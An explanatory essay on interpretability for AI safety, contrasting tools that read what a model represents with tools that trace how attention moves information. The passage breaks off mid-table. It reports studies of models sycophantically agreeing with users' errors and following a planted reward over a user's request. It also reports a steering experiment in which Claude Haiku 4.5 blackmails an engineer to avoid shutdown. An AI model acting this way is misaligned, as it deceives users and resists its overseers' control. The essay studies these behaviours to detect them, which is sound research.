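# Information routing or content representation: which should safety-relevant interpretability target?

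## How a transformer stores information and how it moves it

Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models work internally. Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer and tries to work out how they produce its behaviour. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from safety. A model can pass every test its developers think of and still misbehave in a situation they never tried, and studying its internals might reveal the problems those tests missed.

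Interpretability researchers can study what information is present at some point in a language model's computation, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. They can also study how information got from one place to another, and why it went there. It is hard to judge which of these safety work should target without knowing how a language model is built.

### One prompt, from tokens to answer

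Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "No" to the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is red?" and "Yes" when "yellow" replaces "red". The prompt is a variant of one that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the same model in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

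The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers fixed during training. From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. At the start the vector at "banana" encodes little beyond the word itself. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network of the conventional kind. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

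$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales things.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this equation over all the layers: the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that any component has added since. The value of such a vector at one layer for one token is an activation, and activations are the raw material of nearly every method in interpretability.

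Most of this picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some component deletes it.

After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities, and here "No" has the highest.

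The final position comes after the question mark, though, and its vector initially held no information about bananas or the colour red. Attention heads must have brought that information over, because they are the only components that move information between positions. MLPs act on each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe the usual division of labour as attention routing and combining information across positions, while MLPs transform features and retrieve stored facts.

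### The two circuits of an attention head

An attention head has to settle which earlier positions to take information from and what to take. Different weights handle each job.

The query-key circuit, or QK circuit, handles the first. For a destination position with residual stream $x_q$ and a candidate source position with residual stream $x_k$, the head computes an attention score

$$s_{qk} = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k$$

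where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices the model learned in training. The vector $W_Q x_q$ is the query, $W_K x_k$ is the key, and the score is high when the two line up. (Real models also divide by a constant to keep the numbers moderate.) The score therefore depends on what is in the stream at both ends.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights add up to 1 and one position can gain weight only if others lose it. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, for example, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the second score to 3 lowers the first position's weight to 26%, although its own score hasn't changed. A head may therefore give a token little weight only because another token scored higher.

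The output-value circuit, or OV circuit, handles the second job. It applies two further matrices to each source position and adds up the results according to the attention weights $A_{qk}$:

$$\text{output at } q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_O W_V x_k$$

The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which we run a model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. If the model has no MLPs, its logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity came from the choice of where to attend.

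This separation produces characteristic mistakes. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a single head might raise the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Because the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which preposition is attending, the same head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

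Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found the same split in a much larger model. They gave Llama-3 four-option factual questions that it answered correctly, then added a persuasive passage arguing for a wrong option, and kept the cases where the model switched. One head, number 24 in layer 17, mattered far more than any other. Its OV circuit does little more than copy whichever option the head attends to into the stream at the final position. When the researchers restored only the head's attention weights from the run without the passage, the probability of the right answer rose by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's entire output raised it by 47, so most of the head's contribution to the error came from where it attended.

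Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, rather than the standard design, in which each head has its own. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares one model family of each type at sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters and reports that attention type predicts circuit layout better than size does. Findings about routing in one architecture may not carry over to another.

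### Composition

Heads in later layers read a stream that earlier heads have written to, so one head's output can become another head's input. Researchers call this composition, and there is one kind for each of a head's three inputs. In query-composition, an earlier head changes the query at the destination. In key-composition, it changes the key at a source position, and so changes how much attention that position receives. In value-composition, it changes what the later head copies.

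Elhage and colleagues distinguish value-composition from query- and key-composition. Two heads chained through their values only move information in two hops, so the pair can be treated as a single "virtual" head. Query- and key-composition change the attention pattern itself, and no single head is equivalent to a pair composed in this way. The best-known product of composition is the induction head, which continues text that appeared earlier in the prompt.

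The persuasion result is a case of key-composition. Sun and colleagues traced the error at layer 17 to heads several layers earlier, which attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and change the representations of the answer options. This alters the options' keys, so head 24 attends to the wrong option. Head 24 still copies correctly from the option it attends to, and studying it alone would not show what caused the error.

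### Concepts as directions

Networks mostly do not give each concept its own neuron, although that would be the simplest way to store concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and their activity alone is a poor guide to what the network is representing.

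The leading alternative is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, usually called features. On this view an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. For the residual stream this is a natural assumption. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Its individual coordinates have no special status, and there is no reason to expect a concept to sit on one of them.

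A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this to store many more features than they have dimensions. The drawback is interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of this, in which a network compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then estimates the original list as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network keeps only the two most important features if the features are active most of the time. If each feature is rarely active, two are seldom active at once, so the network stores more than two.

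Researchers therefore have to find the directions before they can read a model. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, finds the direction for one property they chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds a large set of directions without labels.

Both ideas remain hypotheses, as Barez and colleagues stress, and there are known exceptions, such as truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace and that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. For example, a detector fitted to sentences like "Paris is in France" may be useless on "Paris is not in Italy".

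### Patching and steering

A direction can accurately track a concept even if the model never uses that direction. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation, which they can do in two basic ways.

Patching takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used it to study why models give in to users who are wrong. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a multiple-choice question that it answers correctly (the answer is D, helium). They ran it again with a sentence added in which the user says the answer is B, and this time the model agreed. Then they repeated the second run while replacing the residual stream at the final position, at one layer only, with its value from the first run. With $\Delta$ as the logit of the right answer minus the logit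 of the user's answer, the effect at layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

Across many such questions, patching at early layers had no effect because the opinion only reached the final position later. From around layer 12, the patch began to restore the right answer. Chen and colleagues also ran a control with no opinion, swapping the labels so that helium became option B. There the patch had no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The user's opinion therefore reaches the final position about five layers before the answer does. By patching single heads, they then found a small set of early heads that carry the opinion. Removing these heads eliminated most of the sycophancy and reduced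 accuracy on plain questions only slightly, though in the two other models tested the signal was spread over more heads.

Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature direction in an activation and recording how the output changes. Kamath and colleagues turned a "yellow" feature down and a "red" feature up in the query-side input to a few heads on the yellow version of the banana prompt. The answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Sun and colleagues steered one direction in the keys of a chosen answer option, and the model picked that option more often. Injecting the signal into the values had a negligible effect.

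Disabling heads and steering can both mislead. When researchers disable one head, others downstream sometimes compensate, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is. Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of all heads to break one simple copying behaviour, and needed fewer than half as many once they froze the attention of the rest. Steering can instead make a direction look more important than it is, because a large enough push along it can change the output even if the model rarely uses that direction by itself.

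### The two targets

A content method identifies what information is present in a model's activations at some point. Examples are probes, sparse autoencoders, and natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation into text and back. A routing method identifies which information moves through a model, where it moves from and to, and what made it move. Examples are attention-head analysis, path tracing, and QK attribution, which breaks an attention score down into the features that produced it. Patching and steering fit neither category. Patching can test a claim about content, if it replaces a whole activation, or about routing, if it replaces only the attention weights, as Sun and colleagues did.

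The banana prompt shows why the line between storing and moving information is blurry. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out that bananas are yellow and then compares that with the colour in the question, as they had expected. Instead, certain heads attend from the colour word back to "banana" when the two fit together, and other heads do so when they clash. With "red", the clash heads attend, and their OV circuits write a "discordant statement" feature into the residual stream, which leads to "No". A method that targets content would find that feature, while one that targets routing would find the heads. But the QK circuit matches content at two positions and the OV circuit delivers more content, so an account of the routing would explain very little without the features. An account of the features wouldn't explain much without the heads either, because the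 "banana" features that contributed to the verdict were similar in both versions of the prompt, and the main difference was which heads carried them.

MLPs also complicate the distinction between storing information and moving it, because they turn some features into others without moving anything between positions. A method that follows only attention will miss these changes.

Even so, the distinction matters in practice. Many studies have found that models separate true statements from false ones along linear directions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) reproduces the effect in a one-layer toy model and shows one way it can arise. If an auditor finds the signal for "this statement is false" active while a model agrees with a user's mistake, the auditor learns that the error registered somewhere in the model, but not what the model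 does with that signal.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a small case where a model seems not to use a truth signal that a probe can read. In Minerva-7B, an Italian model, their probe for truth was right 77% of the time, but deleting its direction never brought back a correct answer that a planted falsehood had displaced. Deleting the direction of the false word itself brought back 11 of 25. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting a truth signal is an odd way to try to make a model more truthful.

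*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) has the better evidence. Across twelve open-weight models, many of the same heads carry a "this is wrong" signal both when the model judges an isolated claim and when a user presses it to agree with an error. Silencing those heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%, so the heads were suppressing sycophancy in that model. Pandey then trained two models to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but a probe for the signal scored within 0.05 AUROC of its earlier result, so it barely reflected the change in behaviour (AUROC scores a detector from 0.5, which is chance, to 1.0, which is perfect). Studying the heads has limits of its own, because silencing the shared set in 70-billion-parameter models did not have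 the effect it had in small ones, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

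## The case for reading what a model represents

When a model misbehaves, the people responsible for it usually want to know what it represented internally at the time, for example whether it represented the action as forbidden or the situation as a test. Content methods try to answer such questions directly by looking for that information in the model's activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also explains that reading the model's output may not be enough, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Overseers who read only the text will therefore miss more.

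Researchers have four main ways of reading activations, which differ mostly in how much someone has to decide in advance.

### Linear probes

To train a linear probe for truth, a researcher writes pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in as little else as possible ("Gold is a metal", "Gold is a gas"), runs the model on all of them, and stores the activation at the last token of each, at some middle layer. The next step is to find a direction. Geiger (2024), in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, describes the simplest recipe, which averages the activations for each class and subtracts one average from the other:

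$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

Logistic regression, a common alternative, fits the $w$ that best separates the two classes. For a new text, the probe computes $w^\top h$ and compares it with a threshold. The researcher sets this threshold according to how many false alarms they will accept.

Reading a model's representations with probes takes very little compute. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a probe on a 4,096-number activation adds about 8,000. A developer could run hundreds of probes on every token and increase the total computation by less than 0.1%.

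Labels are not always necessary. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, put each text into a template that asks about the concept, take the differences between pairs of activations, and use the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-Chat-70B scored 29.9% in the standard evaluation, which counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Choosing the answer that scored highest on a truthfulness direction raised this to as much as 69.8%. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model often has the information needed to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer anyway. Much of the gain doesn't require reading activations, though, because asking the model to rate how true each answer was already raised the score to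 59.2%.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe answers one question, and somebody has to think of the question first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of features from unlabelled activations. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

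Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction. The standard training loss is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, which drives most of the strengths to zero on any token, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Without the second term, the autoencoder could reconstruct activations perfectly using features that people can't interpret. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active, so some newer designs drop it and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

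The features come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the text snippets that activate it most and ask a language model what the snippets have in common. They may also check which output tokens the feature makes more likely.

Geiger doubts that SAEs are the right tool for any concept a researcher can already describe, because the examples needed to specify what the feature should do can also train a probe, and the probe will be better. The remaining use for SAEs is discovering concepts the researcher can't already describe, which is what an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model needs most.

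### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. The prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add one activation $v_i$ at each placeholder, scaled to match the size of what is already there:

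$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The oracle then learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant is using, and others are yes-or-no classification questions. A third group needs no labelling, because the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

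Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, a large improvement over the 4% achieved by the best earlier interpretability method. An auditor who relied on them would still usually get the wrong word.

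An oracle's success is also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. The question can also suggest the answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian, "yes" is an easy guess.

### Natural language autoencoders

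Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor (AR) reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The pair trains to minimise

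$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)$$

The idea is that a description from which one can recover the activation must contain most of the information in it.

Both models start as copies of the target, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training them right away fails because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this warm start, the pair recovers about 30–40% of the variance in activations.

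The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It generates several descriptions of the same activation $h$, each description $z$ gets a reward of $-\|h - AR(z)\|^2$, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time, by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. After training, the pair recovers 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

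The loss doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could in principle learn a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. The warm start is a subtler worry, because it trains the verbalizer to write what Claude guesses a model would be thinking.

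Some evidence suggests that NLAs find things the model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. Under almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the document alone, so this test leaves less room for NLAs to improve on a stronger model's answers.

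NLAs suit the early stage of an investigation because nobody has to supply a question or a theory of the mechanism, and Anthropic has used them this way in pre-release audits. However, their descriptions can contain made-up claims, and generating descriptions takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window and describing the average. This helped catch fabricated records, where the signal lasts for the whole fabricated passage, as long as the window was no longer than the passage. It made secret words harder to detect because they show up mainly at one position.

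No tool for reading content fully combines low compute use with the ability to find things no one thought to look for. Probes can run on every token, but they find only what someone trained them to find. NLAs can reveal something unexpected, but they take so much compute that an auditor can run them on only a small share of tokens. SAEs come closest to offering both advantages, though they are limited to a fixed set of features.

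### The argument for working top-down

Zou and colleagues had a more ambitious reason for concentrating on representations, drawn from neuroscience. On what they call the Sherringtonian view, thought results from connections between particular neurons, so explaining it means tracing circuits. On the Hopfieldian view, thought results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons, which can be studied without knowing how the neurons are connected. Their programme, representation engineering, follows the Hopfieldian view. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides it into two steps, finding the representation of a high-level concept and then using it to control the model.

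Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) turn this into an argument against the alternative in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. (Hendrycks also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*.) They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up neurons. They argue that in neural networks, as in other complex systems, the useful regularities appear at a higher level.

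They also argue from compression. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, we would hardly need the weights. Any explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave things out, and it will leave out the rare cases, where safety problems tend to be.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review a decade of interpretability methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model used for a single task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Models also often behave much the same after researchers delete entire layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that individual components matter less than how they are organised.

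The compression argument also applies to representation engineering. If short explanations fail because they omit rare cases, representation engineering should fail too, since a single direction for honesty is a far cruder summary than a circuit. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that they want to control models rather than explain them, but control also has to work in the rare cases. Layer deletion is a problem for anyone who studies components one at a time, but it doesn't rule out regularities in how groups of components pass information along.

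The track record is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't favour content over routing. Several of the listed failures were attempts to read content, including one with SAEs, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building up an understanding of a model from small parts, which people can do with features as easily as with attention heads.

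In *SAE vs. RepE*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, the poster asks why SAEs and representation engineering can't both be useful, and cites two successes for SAEs. The first is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought it up constantly. In the second, researchers replaced a model's "Texas" features with "China" features, and its answer about a state capital changed to match. A commenter found that the researchers in the second case had multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the features had separated the concepts cleanly, multiplying the Texas features by 0 should have been enough to remove them. The commenter still wanted more research on SAEs, preferably on their known faults, such as finding different features each time they are trained on the same data.

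Keeping both approaches seems right, if incomplete, with probes used for known concepts and SAEs or NLAs for unknown ones. Meanwhile, the large labs have moved somewhat towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

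### Readable but unused

The weak point of the case for content is its assumption that what a researcher can read in a model tells them something about what the model will do. Barez and colleagues list three ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may not use the property, or the probe may be powerful enough to score well by exploiting noise.

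Control tasks deal with the last of these. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained probes to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. This is one reason safety researchers mostly use linear probes.

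*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task looks little like language, because it requires "love" to always be a noun or always be a verb, and that the best model for the task is one that only memorises. But even an ideal control task would show only that the information is there.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, another early model. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. Removing detailed parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so BERT was using the parts of speech. A probe could find the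 starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, removing it lowered accuracy by about a point. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

Six is a small sample, and the method is blunt. Erasing grammatical dependencies meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

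Newer studies find the same gap in larger models. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B converse with partners at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, who never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, at 79% against 25% for chance. But patching in the difference between two levels at layer 8 produced only 1% of the full effect on the last layer. Patching at layer 36 produced 86%, and by layer 40 the probe was close to chance. An auditor who steered at the most readable layer would therefore have achieved almost nothing. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations, and it measures effect mainly with a probe, though a check without one put the transition at about the same depth.

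Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B down into SAE features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how much the model's True or False answer depended on them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Deleting features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on, and 1% for random features. The 27% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose those features partly for their influence on the answer. The small overlap matters more, because it means that most of the features this probe relies on have little to do with how the model answers.

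Information can also affect a model's output when probes can barely decode it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models that count objects and found that patching certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A negative probe result is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is safe.

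### Replies from steering

Defenders of content methods have taken this objection seriously from the start. Zou and colleagues say that reading a direction only establishes a correlation, and they describe three further kinds of experiment. Researchers can push the activation along the direction and see whether behaviour changes. They can delete the direction, as Elazar and colleagues did, and a drop in performance shows that it was necessary. Or they can delete the concept completely and put back only the direction they found, and a recovery in performance shows that it was sufficient. Zou and colleagues mostly ran the first kind.

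NLAs offer an unusually direct version of steering. A researcher edits the description, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference to the model's activation:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with the word "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of that line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with the related words, and the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the model gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit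 mentioned no numbers. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Since steering can exaggerate a direction's importance, it is weaker evidence that the representation was responsible on the occasion an auditor cares about.

A probe that reliably fires when a model is about to misbehave would be useful as an alarm even if the model ignored the direction it reads, just as a smoke detector is useful although smoke doesn't start fires. But this depends on the correlation holding up in deployment and after further training, and a correlation is more likely to break if nobody knows what sustains it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar criticism of NLAs, arguing that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what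 the activation does. Bazzani and Mossing's results give this some support, since reconstruction kept improving during training while the descriptions got worse at mentioning the methods behind the model's answers to maths problems.

A more practical test is whether reading activations helps anyone predict behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave an AI agent a transcript and asked how likely a particular change to the prompt was to change what the model did. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Bazzani and Mossing report that these tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better tools for reading activations won't help, and auditors will have to answer such questions by intervening or by following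 connections.

Connections can already help identify which features matter. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are both active on a question about the colour of grass and that look alike under the usual labelling methods. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second feeds into features for web colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question is about the code for green. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature that mattered from ten groups of lookalikes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw what each feature connects to.

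That is still far from reliable, but the same approach worked in a higher-stakes case. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to represent desperation, and the researchers tested them in a scenario where the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Turning up one feature made the model blackmail the engineer, while turning up the others had no effect. That feature was also the only one whose connections suggested it was involved in acting on desperation rather than talking about it.

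## The case for tracing how information moves

The argument for routing methods starts from the fact that a model can represent information it doesn't use. The model's behaviour depends on the information that later components read, so explaining that behaviour requires finding out what they read and why.

A more ambitious argument is that knowing a model's mechanisms could let developers predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. A mechanism is more like a rule that applies to new inputs, whereas a probe's accuracy is known only for the inputs it was run on. Developers can't test every situation a model will meet, so such rules would be very valuable if routing methods could find them.

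### Why early attribution graphs left out attention

Much of Anthropic's circuit work uses attribution graphs, which map how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing their own input. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders lets researchers describe each MLP's computation as a short list of features that people can label.

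*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers turn this into a replacement for the whole model. They add error nodes, which correct for the transcoders' errors so that the replacement's output on the prompt exactly matches the original's. They also freeze the attention patterns, so every attention weight keeps the value it had when the original model processed the prompt.

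They freeze attention because each edge in the graph is supposed to be the amount that one feature contributed to another, and these amounts add up neatly only if the influences are linear. The softmax that computes attention weights isn't linear, but once the weights are held constant, a head just multiplies vectors by a matrix and moves the results, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues.

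The drawback is that the graph then doesn't explain why each head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a question asking what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The original attribution graph showed a strong edge from "B" features on the option's label to the output "B", which only means that the model answered B because it attended to B. The graph left out how the model chose which option to attend to, which is the hard part of a multiple-choice question. It also added together the effects of all the heads that could have carried the information, so it didn't show which ones did. Kamath and colleagues write that these gaps make attribution graphs "useless" on many prompts.

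Anthropic's researchers had already tried other ways of breaking attention down. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multi-token transcoders, which learn features together with the mix of heads that carries each one. Many of these features were easy to interpret, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. But the transcoders borrowed their attention patterns from the original model, so they couldn't explain those patterns either. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the main remaining problem was to understand why models attend where they do.

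### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues' solution, published in July 2025, relies on the fact that the attention score is simple until softmax is applied. If an SAE has already rewritten the residual streams at the query and key positions as sums of features, one can substitute these sums into the formula for the score and multiply out:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \beta_j \left(\phi_i^T W_Q^T W_K \phi_j\right)$$

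Here $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the query position, $\beta_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the key position, and the bracket is a fixed number that measures how strongly this head pairs the two features. Each side also has a bias and an error term for what the SAE doesn't capture, which enter the sum the same way features do. The terms add up exactly to the score. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the feature labels on the largest pairs.

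Suppose a model is about to answer a question with two options. At the final position, an "answer requested" feature has strength 2 and the bias has strength 1. Option B carries a "correct" feature with strength 3, and option A carries an "incorrect" feature with strength 3.

| Option | Query side | Key side | Pair weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | answer requested (2) | correct (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
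| B | bias (1) | correct (3) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A | answer requested (2) | incorrect (3) | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| A | bias (1) | incorrect (3) | 0 | 0 |

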